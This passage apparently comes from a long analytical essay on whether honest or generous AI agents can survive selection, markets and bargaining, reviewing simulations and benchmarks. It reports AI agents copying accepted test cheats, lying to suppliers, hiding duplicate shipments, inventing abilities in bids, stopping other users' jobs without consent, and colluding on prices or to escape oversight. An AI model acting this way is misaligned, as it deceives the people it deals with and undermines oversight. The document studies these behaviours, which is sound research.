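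The last term of the Price equation covers this kind of change, which happens within a lineage. The Moran process leaves it out because each agent keeps its type until it is replaced. Vaid's agents had fixed weights and gained no extra copies by cheating, but their honesty still collapsed within a few rounds. A community of scrupulous AIs could in principle become unscrupulous this way long before selection had time to take effect.

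It is less clear how long the damage lasts. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation than agents that had not (70% against 32%). But the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So the habit seems to depend mostly on what is in an agent's current context. It might last longer in an AI with a long memory, or in one whose developer trains it on records of accepted work.

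An AI model can also keep its scruples when it sees examples of cheating. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but mentions another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### The missing experiment

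The studies differ in what agents pass on and what makes it spread, and these differences limit what each study can show about a benevolent AI.

| Study | What passes from agent to agent | What spreads | Do agents know the rules? | Does anyone give without return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | The attitudes of high scorers | Yes, though some cases disguise the game | Only by accident |
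| Vallinder and Hughes | Written advice | The strategies of the richer half | Yes | No, all aim to get rich |
| Willis and colleagues | A choice of model and instruction | The choices of better-paid users | Yes | Some contribute almost regardless, but share the benefit |
| Zhou and colleagues | A parent's moral type | The types that raise children | Yes | Universal agents come close, but others can repay them |
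| Gupta and colleagues | Beliefs and a group rule | Whatever agents learn from peers and vote for | No | Altruists hold back, but share the lake |
| Vaid | Examples of work | Visible cheats | Yes | Not tested |

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) includes sacrifices that bring the agent nothing in return. In its simulation, 225 agents chose where to live among nine city districts, each of which was most pleasant when half full. An agent could sometimes make the city as a whole better off by moving somewhere worse for itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently put the city's welfare ahead of their own. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly favored their own welfare, but became more altruistic when agents could post on a shared message board. The agents' choices did not affect which of them survived, so the study shows their inclinations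 but not whether those inclinations would last.

None of these studies tests whether unreturned giving survives selection, but the experiment would be easy to run. Twelve agents would all play the same cooperative strategies, and four of them would give a tenth of every score to recipients outside the game, who can't play or tell anyone about the gift. The experimenter would then copy agents in proportion to the scores they have left. By the Moran formula, the donors should take over in 21% of runs, compared with 33% if they gave nothing, and 500 runs would be enough to detect the difference. If they gave only a hundredth, they should take over in 32% of runs, and detecting the difference would take about 5,000 runs. Chance matters less in larger populations. If 40 of 120 agents gave a tenth, they should take over in about one run in 4,600.

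That calculation doesn't require a language model. Simulations would be more useful for testing whether AI agents depart from its result under different conditions. In one version, the other players could see the donations. The donors would break even if partners treated them well enough to raise their earnings by about 11%, and the difference in donors' earnings between the secret and public versions would measure what a reputation for charity is worth among AIs. In another, the donors could decide when to give, which would show whether they are as patient as Christiano's argument requires and whether they eventually give.

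A third version would put the donations in a shared record, as in Vaid, where agents that had never thought of giving could come across them. Cheating spread through such records even when the cheating agents gained nothing from it. Whether generosity would spread the same way is unknown. If it did, generous agents could survive by converting their rivals and would not have to outgrow them.

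## What markets reward in AI systems

In most of these simulations the experimenters decided what earned points, but in a market the buyers decide, and they can pay only for what they notice. A customer buying a soda in the lobby notices the price and whether the can is cold. He may never learn that one vending machine's AI is honest with its wholesaler and donates to a malaria charity.

### A market that charged by the word

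Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave twenty AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. A typical problem was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one result from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

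When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. The new agent received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. Sonnet 4.6 also did the rewording, and nobody told it or the agents how the market paid. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan how to get rich.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a control that had no payments or bankruptcies. These are the averages:

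| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

By the end, agents in the first market had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the second had "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

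At the start, an average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units a round and would go bankrupt in its fifth round. By the last round, the average agent was earning about 70 units a round in the first market but still losing about 60 in the second, because only agents that wrote fewer than 100 tokens could make a profit there. Accuracy might have fallen further with more rounds.

In the control, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. Accuracy rose there too, perhaps because Sonnet 4.6 tends to elaborate on instructions when it rewords them, although with only ten runs the rise could be chance. The fines therefore may not explain all of the rise from 37% to 94% that occurred under them. Compared with the control, the fines added 27 points to accuracy, while the charge for tokens subtracted 57. Vallinder and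 Hughes had no such control in their experiment with inherited advice, so some of the changes they saw may have come from how their agents rewrote strategies.

### Traits that travel together

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nobody paid for wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Biologists call traits that vary together correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens written was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the control, so it came from the model, not the market.

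The Price equation gives the size of the effect. If an agent's success depends only on trait *x*, and a second trait *y* tends to rise or fall with *x* along a straight line, then selection changes the average of *y* by

Δȳ = [Cov(x, y) / Var(x)] × Δx̄

The fraction is the slope of that line. If it is zero, selection on *x* leaves *y* alone.

Suppose AIs that are patient with confused customers write 40 more tokens per answer than those that aren't. Charging for tokens would make the patient AIs less common, even though no buyer objects to patience. If they also made fewer mistakes, fines for errors would make them more common. Whether a kind trait spreads when nobody pays for it therefore depends on which other traits come with it, and nobody has measured that well for language models. Pilgrim and colleagues mention one suggestive case, in which models trained to write insecure code began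 to misbehave in unrelated ways. Good traits might be linked in a similar way.

Chance can also spread a trait that nobody pays for. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, so any habit of that founder that survived the rewording would have spread to all of them. For example, a terse founder that happened to be kind could have filled the market with terse, kind agents.

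Donations are different because they leave an AI with less money. Suppose an agent in the market with fines never made a mistake and gave away a tenth of its income. It would keep 90 units a round, while an agent that donated nothing and made one mistake in 25 rounds would average 80. The donor would never go bankrupt, but only the five most profitable agents could have descendants. As in the growth model, its skill could make up for its donations only until rivals caught up. Once five other agents had stopped making mistakes and gave nothing, the donor would have no more descendants.

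### Winning over an audience

Unlike Pilgrim's agents, the models in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had an audience to persuade. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they liked better. The model then trained on the winners. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

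The table shows results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not made a model more persuasive.

| Task and model | Win rate against its untrained version | Problem | Messages with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
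| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise the relative changes, which sound much worse. Qwen's gain of 7.5 points in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but neither pair comes from a single trained model. The model that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before.

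The absolute rates matter for a scrupulous AI because they limit how much of the gain could have come from lying. In sales, the trained Llama misrepresented the product in about three more pitches per thousand. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a sale, they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points it gained. Unless GPT-4o missed many falsehoods, an honest seller could have made nearly all of the same gain. It might have had to use phrases like "high-quality materials", which one trained model added to a product whose description didn't mention any material.

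On social media, falsehoods could explain up to 3.1 of Qwen's 7.5 points, but they probably explain less. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when its source article said at least 78. The two extra deaths probably didn't win over any readers. The error looks more like a correlated trait that came along with a more vivid style.

The result also depends on the audience. The main experiment used people with life stories. When El and Zou replaced them with people described only by facts such as age, education and income, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

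Real people also preferred the sales pitches from trained models, choosing them over the originals in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only had to say which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't buy the products and find out whether the claims were true, such as whether a watch case was silicone. El and Zou think that real users, who know things the model didn't tell them, might punish invented claims, which would reduce the harm.

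### Bidding for contracts

Lying seems to work much better than honesty in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where pairs of AIs competed for 50 imaginary contracts. Each bidder had a private description of its true abilities, costs and schedule. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said about themselves. An auditor, also GPT-4o, saw everything and counted the false claims. After a session, a bidder could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions once.

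When their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models tested won an average of 6% of contracts before the rewriting and 37% afterwards, although their abilities had not changed. Ying and colleagues conclude that competing agents tend to become deceptive because deception helps them win.

However, the bidders already made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions before the rewriting, compared with 94% after it, and the average number of false claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7. So small an increase is unlikely to have multiplied the win rate by six. The bidders may have learned to tell more convincing lies, or to write better bids.

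Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to become more honest when rewriting their instructions. These bidders could also win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But under this guidance, Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, made more than five false claims per session, while bidders with no guidance made fewer than four. The researchers interpret this as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but by their own definition the measure counts deceptive claims. The experiment therefore had no truly honest bidder to compare with the deceptive ones.

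When bidders applied their new instructions to nine unfamiliar contracts, Qwen3-Max won all of them if it had practised deception and 67% if it had practised honesty. Ying and colleagues therefore call honesty fragile. But an honest bidder can win only the contracts that suit its abilities, while a bidder that invents abilities can appear to suit every contract. The client benefits when an honest bidder that can't do the job loses. In this experiment nobody had to do any work, so the client never discovered that it had hired the wrong bidder.

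### AI shopkeepers

Generosity can cost a real shop money more directly. In 2025 Anthropic, with Andon Labs, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, talked Claude into handing out discount codes. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from selling a batch of metal cubes for less than it had paid. One customer asked whether a 25% employee discount made sense when 99% of customers were employees. Claude conceded the point and announced an end to discount codes, but resumed offering them within days.

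This does not show benevolence losing to the market, because Claude gave to whoever asked most persistently, and its beneficiaries were technology workers who wanted tungsten. It also failed to take money that customers offered. When one offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claude said it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one he refused, and he tripled the number of refunds. Even so, the shop rarely had a week in which it lost money. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that Claude had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It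 suspects that training in helpfulness had led the models to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Since the shop improved while both AI managers were still handing out refunds, leniency was probably not its biggest problem.

A benevolent AI could avoid most of these losses by deciding in advance how much to give and to whom. The employees also kept testing what they could get from Claude, and unlimited generosity attracts people who do this.

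### The newest vending contests

In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against one another in Andon Labs' simulated business Arena. According to Andon Labs, Sol won three of them and finished with an average of $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus and $7,930 for Grok. All three lied to suppliers. Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok misbehaved in the most ways, and had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, but finished with the least money on average.

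None of these games had an honest player, so they can't show how much honesty hurts a player's results. An earlier contest comes closer. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 using clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and denied customers their refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the result, though Andon Labs confirms that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real. When each system plays alone, Opus 4.7 does better, averaging $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524 on Andon Labs' leaderboard. So the more honest system won the direct contest even though it seems to be worse at running the business. This is a single pairing, and nobody knows whether clean tactics contributed to the win.

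The rules of the test favour unscrupulous AIs. Only the final balance counts, so a lie on day 360 of the year can hardly harm an AI. Andon Labs says that sales depend on things like the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, but its list doesn't include how the AI treated earlier customers. In a real lobby, a customer who was refused a two-dollar refund would tell other people in the building.

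Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than the versions before it, but Claude Fable 5 behaved worse again. If competition were eroding scruples, they might have declined steadily from one version to the next. The paper's explanation is that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, and then find ways to justify this to themselves. If that is right, an AI may lose its scruples during training, before any customer uses it.

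Cooperation among sellers does not always benefit buyers. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that AIs in simple market games cooperated when their instructions suggested it and they could see one another's moves, but the games' payoffs did not count effects on customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Its rivals had reason to feel cheated, but customers got cheaper drinks.

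### The effect of competition on people

Humans have competed in markets for much longer than AI systems have, and economists still argue over whether competition makes people behave worse. A single experiment can't settle the question because the result depends so much on the design. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore asked other research teams to design experiments. They randomly picked 45 of the 95 designs they received and ran them online with 18,123 participants. Overall, competition made people behave slightly less morally, but the true effect varied a good deal between designs, by about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single experiment.

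This is a reason to be careful with any one simulated market, including those above, because two reasonable researchers could build different bidding arenas and get opposite answers. The small average effect is also less reassuring for AIs than for people. An AI that cheats profitably can be copied, unlike the human participants, so even a slight advantage for bad behaviour would compound under selection.

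### Buyers who check

The market that fined wrong answers produced accurate agents because every error came to light. Suppose a buyer both charges for tokens and fines errors, and has to choose between two agents that match the final averages of Pilgrim's two markets. The careful agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time. The silent one writes 160 tokens and is wrong 90% of the time. With a fine of 500, their expected costs per answer are

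careful: 443 + 0.06 × 500 = 473

silent: 160 + 0.90 × 500 = 610

The careful agent has lower costs, so it would spread. But if the buyer catches only half of the errors, the careful agent's cost becomes 458 and the silent agent's 385, and the silent agent wins. The buyer has to catch at least two-thirds of the errors for the careful agent to win. Many buyers can catch that share of errors in arithmetic, but far fewer can do so in legal advice or tell whether an AI considered their interests at all.

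When buyers can't check quality, honest sellers may leave the market even if nobody copies the dishonest ones. The economist George Akerlof explained this in 1970 with the example of used cars. Suppose an honest AI spends $10 to do a job properly, a dishonest one spends $4 to fake it, and a buyer values a proper job at $14 and a fake one at nothing. If half the sellers are honest and the buyer can't tell which, a job is worth only $7 to him on average, which is less than an honest seller spends doing it. Honest sellers can stay in business only if they make up at least about 71% of the market.

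AI might make sellers' claims easier to check. El and Zou expect that AIs will increasingly buy on people's behalf, and a buying AI could compare every claim with the manufacturer's data sheet, which no human shopper has time to do. But it could also be easier to fool than a person, since sellers could train against copies of it. GPT-4o was a poor client in the bidding arena, though it had no data sheets to consult.

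People other than the buyer can also do the checking. American law forbids deceptive selling, so the invented silicone case could get a real company into trouble. Companies that provide AI can also refuse to help. OpenAI rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election material through its service, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### Who benefits and who chooses

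Firms have good reasons to pay for systems they can trust. If one AI has a 1% chance each year of causing its owner a $500,000 loss and another has a 0.1% chance, the second is worth up to $4,500 a year more. An honest AI could earn this premium as long as owners can tell the two apart.

But the premium rewards an AI for being safe for its owner. When Opus 5.5 lied to a wholesaler, the lie helped the owner and harmed the wholesaler. An owner who found out might worry that it would lie to him too, or he might be delighted. To borrow Boudry and Friederich's comparison, guard dog breeders want a dog that is gentle with the family, and they don't much mind how it treats strangers. So a market favours honesty most strongly when the people whom honesty protects also choose which AI to deal with, and when they find out how it behaved while they can still go elsewhere.

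The malaria patients have no such choice, but the people in the lobby could pay for the mosquito nets at little extra cost. Suppose a can sells for $2.00, of which 50 cents is profit. To give away a tenth of its profit and still keep 50 cents, the AI has to charge about $2.06. Some customers would pay that if they read about the nets on a sign on the machine and believed it.

Honesty may need more support than charity to survive competition. Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a can by lying about soda prices, so an honest AI that couldn't bargain the price down another way would have to charge about $2.35 to make the same profit. Customers who would happily pay six cents for mosquito nets may not pay 35 cents for an AI to be honest with a wholesaler they have never met. The wholesaler has a better reason to reward honesty, and it could offer its best price immediately to buyers that never bluff if it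 knew which ones they were.

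## Whether AI systems can hold one another to agreements

A benevolent AI's rival could agree to match its donations. If both AIs in the growth model donate a tenth of their earnings, both grow at 9% and each keeps half of the total for as long as the agreement lasts. The malaria charity gets two units in the first year instead of one. No government has to impose the agreement, but each AI needs a reason to sign it and a reason to comply.

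### A matching pact

A rival that cares a little about malaria might sign. Say it values a unit in the charity's hands at 60% of a unit in its own. It wouldn't donate alone, because it would give up 1 to gain 0.6. Under the pact its donation brings the charity two units, which are worth 1.2 to it. These are its net gains, leaving aside any change in the two AIs' shares:

| | Giver donates a unit | Giver donates nothing |
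|---|---|---|
| Rival donates a unit | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Rival donates nothing | 0.6 | 0 |

The rival prefers the pact to a world where nobody donates, but it does best when the giver donates alone, so it has no reason to sign if it expects the giver to donate anyway. The giver has to be willing to stop donating, and an honest AI can't bluff about that. A giver that is already reinvesting everything to donate later can bargain better, though children go without nets in the meantime. A matched donation is also not quite generosity, since the giver requires something in return, even if the benefit goes to the patients.

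If ten AIs join the pact, each one that gives a unit to the charity gets the other nine to give one too. An AI would therefore gain from the pact even if it valued a unit given to the charity only a little over a tenth as much as a unit it kept. But it would gain more by staying out if the other nine gave anyway. To prevent this, the pact may have to lapse when anyone leaves, which makes it fragile.

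Agreement is easier between AIs that want the same things. In Assadi's example, two socialists can share the expense of printing and distributing political leaflets, but a socialist and a conservative can't.

### Rivals that don't care about the cause

A rival that cares nothing for malaria patients needs some other reason to sign an agreement. Paying it to donate is pointless, because the giver could send the money straight to the charity. Payment makes sense only if the rival can do something that the giver values much more than the rival would lose by doing it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player can earn 1 by walking away, or 0 by doing something that brings the other player 10. If the other player promises to pay 5 for it, both end up with 5. Similarly, a rival whose computers are idle at night might lend them to malaria researchers in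 return for payment.

A power-maximiser will accept a limit on its growth only if refusing would leave it worse off. Suppose a power-maximiser and a generous AI each start with 100 units of resources and earn 10% a year, but spend 3% a year guarding against sabotage by the other, so both grow at 7%. They could agree to stop guarding and each donate 1% a year. Both would then grow at 9%, and after 50 years each would have about 7,400 units instead of 2,900. The power-maximiser would prefer a deal in which both stop guarding but it donates nothing, because it would then grow at 10%. The generous AI would have to refuse that deal and accept 7% growth until the power-maximiser agreed to donate.

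This deal appeals to a rival that wants more resources, but not to one that cares only about having a larger share than the giver. Between two AIs, whatever raises one's share lowers the other's, so they have nothing to trade. Threats might still influence such a rival, but a benevolent AI whose scruples rule out threats would have to leave them to others.

Prosperity might make some rivals easier to deal with. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that richer neighbours are more tempting to rob, but people who have plenty gain less from each extra dollar, so on balance conflict becomes less appealing. Assadi points out that this depends on human psychology. A power-maximiser never has enough, so growing richer wouldn't make it more willing to compromise.

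### Programs that read each other

A rival that signs the pact but secretly keeps its tenth grows at 10% while the giver grows at 9%, as in the original growth model. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a setting in which this cheating fails. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

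The simplest example uses the donation game, where a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. A program called CliqueBot helps only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies help each other and get 2 each, while a program that never helps gets 0 against CliqueBot because its code is different. This works even between strangers who meet only once.

However, CliqueBot would defect against a copy of itself that differed only by an added comment, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to all-out war between incompatible cliques.

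They study a more flexible program, FairBot, which helps if and only if it can prove that the other program will help it. Against a program that never helps, FairBot finds no proof, because none exists, and it refuses. Against a program that always helps, it finds a short proof and helps. Against another FairBot the outcome seems circular, since each will help only if it can first prove that the other will. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter:

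1. Let *S* be the statement "FairBot helps FairBot".
2. FairBot's code makes it help if it finds a proof of *S*. So from the code alone one can prove that if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system of logic can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. In symbols, if ⊢ □S → S, then ⊢ S.
4. So *S* has a proof. Both FairBots find it, and both help.

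A FairBot that can check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself, as long as the limit is high enough. Two FairBots written in different programming languages can also cooperate. In the pact, each AI would run a program that donates a tenth of its earnings if it can prove that the other's program will do the same.

A more trusting program, which helps unless it can prove that the other program will refuse, does surprisingly badly. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when it meets FairBot. Swapping the words "help" and "refuse" throughout FairBot's code produces the trusting program, so the two must do opposite things when they meet. FairBot never helps a program that refuses to help it, so FairBot must refuse while the trusting program helps. Two trusting programs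 also refuse each other, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of refusal.

These are the points that the program on the left gets against each opponent:

| | Always helps | Never helps | FairBot | Trusting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Never helps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Trusting program | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A benevolent AI that gives its rivals the benefit of the doubt could therefore lose to one that demands proof.

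Duclaux and colleagues also simulated selection among eight programs, including these four. In every run from a random starting mix, the population ended up cooperating fully. FairBot sometimes took over, but more often it shared the population with other cooperators, including the program that always helps. Unconditional helpers are easy to exploit when they are on their own, but here they survived alongside FairBots, which don't reward cheats. The result depends partly on which programs the researchers included. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

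Unconditional helpers would be less safe among copies of PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed as an improvement on FairBot. PrudentBot helps another program only if it can prove both that the program will help it and that the program would refuse to help one that never helps. It therefore gets 3 points from a program that helps everybody, and gives that program nothing in return. Barasz and colleagues defend this by saying that being kind to such a program is like thanking a cold virus for not being worse by infecting one's friends with it. So a benevolent AI might do well to help malaria patients unconditionally but help its rivals only conditionally.

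### Hidden code and hidden earnings

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept, and Barasz and colleagues call perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. If each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, the advantage of reading code disappears. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, unless the players randomise, the only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, where both refuse to help. In their simulations, cooperation mostly rose as programs learned more about one another, so partial openness would still be useful.

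Today's leading AIs are too opaque for other AIs to read. Assadi doubts that future ones will be much easier to read, though he says they might redesign themselves to be more transparent because it helps them make deals. A matching pact might not require that transparency. A short program that both AIs could read in full could control their bank accounts and send a tenth of each one's earnings to the charity, but it would cover only the money that passed through those accounts.

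A rival that earned 10 units and declared eight would donate only 0.8 and grow at 9.2%. The giver's share would fall to about 48% after 50 years and 29% after 500. So a pact that both sides mostly honour could protect a giver for a long time, but not indefinitely. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing others. An AI might use one to show that it had donated a tenth of its recorded earnings while keeping the amount secret, but the proof couldn't reveal sales it had left out of its records.

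Readable programs can also contain tricks. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which the players could see each other's code. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

### Contracts and deposits

AIs have less need to understand each other when an outsider enforces their agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

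CoopEval compares several such arrangements across four games. The players were six language-model agents, each told to maximise its own points. In the versions with contracts, each agent proposed a contract, all of them voted, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. The versions with a mediator worked similarly, except that agents could let the mediator choose their moves. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, first with all six equally common and then after simulated selection had favoured the high scorers.

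| Arrangement | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with only partners' own records shown | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

With no arrangement to support cooperation, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated much, and selection removed it. Selection favoured cooperation when there was repeated play, a mediator or contracts. This is good evidence that selfish agents can write and accept sensible agreements. But the experiment barely tested whether they could enforce those agreements, because it made every payment automatically.

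The weak results for reputation are discouraging for an AI that hopes to be rewarded for a good record. The agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem that cooperation can be stable under these arrangements covers only outcomes that are better for every player. It therefore doesn't cover a matching pact with a rival that cares nothing for the charity and gets nothing else from the pact.

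Real AIs could secure a contract with deposits. If they inspected each other's accounts once a year, a cheat could keep one year's donation before the other noticed. The first year's donation is one unit, so a deposit of five units would easily deter cheating. But donations grow by 9% a year and exceed five units by the twentieth year, so the deposit has to grow as well. Money in a deposit may also earn less than money in the business, in which case both AIs would lose ground to any AI that hadn't signed. Assadi notes that escrow services which rely on cryptography instead of a bank already exist, though their typical users are criminals.

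### One missed payment

One member can make an agreement among many AIs fail. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five current models in a six-player game. Each player started with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, could contribute 0, 2 or 4 towards a common target of 120, which made the fair share 20 units each. If the group fell short, all the players risked losing whatever they had kept.

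Four of the five models contributed about that much whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and the money helped nobody. These models seem to split costs equally by default, which might make a matching pact easy to propose, but they didn't adjust to what was at stake.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always paid exactly its fair share, and groups made up entirely of it never missed the target. Qwen3-235B usually paid for nine rounds and then skipped the last. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. An extra 2 units, less than 2% of the target, would cover one skipped payment. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pay slightly more than its share, and its groups reached the target much more often than Gemini's when they included a Qwen agent.

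Huynh and colleagues then used the scores to simulate selection. In a population of six, where all the agents play in one group, selection favoured Qwen, because the agent that contributes least ends up ahead of the rest of the group. In a population of 30, agents in failed groups also compete with agents in successful ones, so selection favoured Gemini when the risk was moderate or high. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations. A pact between the only two AIs in a market is like the single group, so an AI that shirks could get ahead of its partner even while harming them both.

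### One AI for everyone

Rivals could avoid some of these problems by building a successor together and handing it their businesses. It might reinvest all its earnings for an agreed period and then divide the proceeds between its makers' goals. Neither maker could then outgrow the other, but each would have to check that the other hadn't hidden something in the design.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives some evidence that sharing one agent works better than negotiation between several. The study compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios involving shared computing budgets, clinic appointments, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. When researchers had to share a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with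 30% for a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other and 7% for a team that couldn't.

Much of this came from confusion rather than greed. In teams of 16, most agents never did anything. In group orders, the agent placing the order had usually received the relevant request but often hadn't read it. When Opus 5 agents were made to read their messages before checkout, 73% of previously failed orders and bookings succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. But GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results, so scruples may have reduced what the group achieved in this case.

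A single agent has an advantage when users want compatible things and trust it to be fair. The experiment doesn't test whether rivals would hand over control. A power-maximiser would presumably agree only if it expected to gain more power than it could alone.

### Threats and outsiders

The devices that make promises credible also make threats credible. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can punish another for any feature of its code. A rival could submit a program that ruins both businesses unless the giver hands over some of its resources. The rival profits if the giver's code shows that it would give in. If the code shows that it never would, a rival that only wants resources has no reason to make the threat. But refusing is dangerous if the rival committed to the threat before it read the code.

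With three AIs, two can also agree to cut out the third. If they are dividing 90 units by majority vote, an equal split gives each 30, but any two of them can vote themselves 45 each. The one left out can then offer one of the others 50, and every later split can be overturned the same way. Barasz and colleagues leave this kind of bargaining as an open problem, and FairBot's logic does not ensure a fair outcome.

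The malaria patients have no vote on what the AIs agree to. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion against everyone else, and Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation partly so that people can prevent AIs from colluding to escape oversight. The two vending-machine AIs could use a binding contract to fix the price of soda as easily as to fund mosquito nets, and a power-maximiser would much prefer to fix prices. The patients benefit only if at least one party insists on including them. That party could also ask for any forfeited deposit to go to the charity, which would give the charity a reason to check the accounts.
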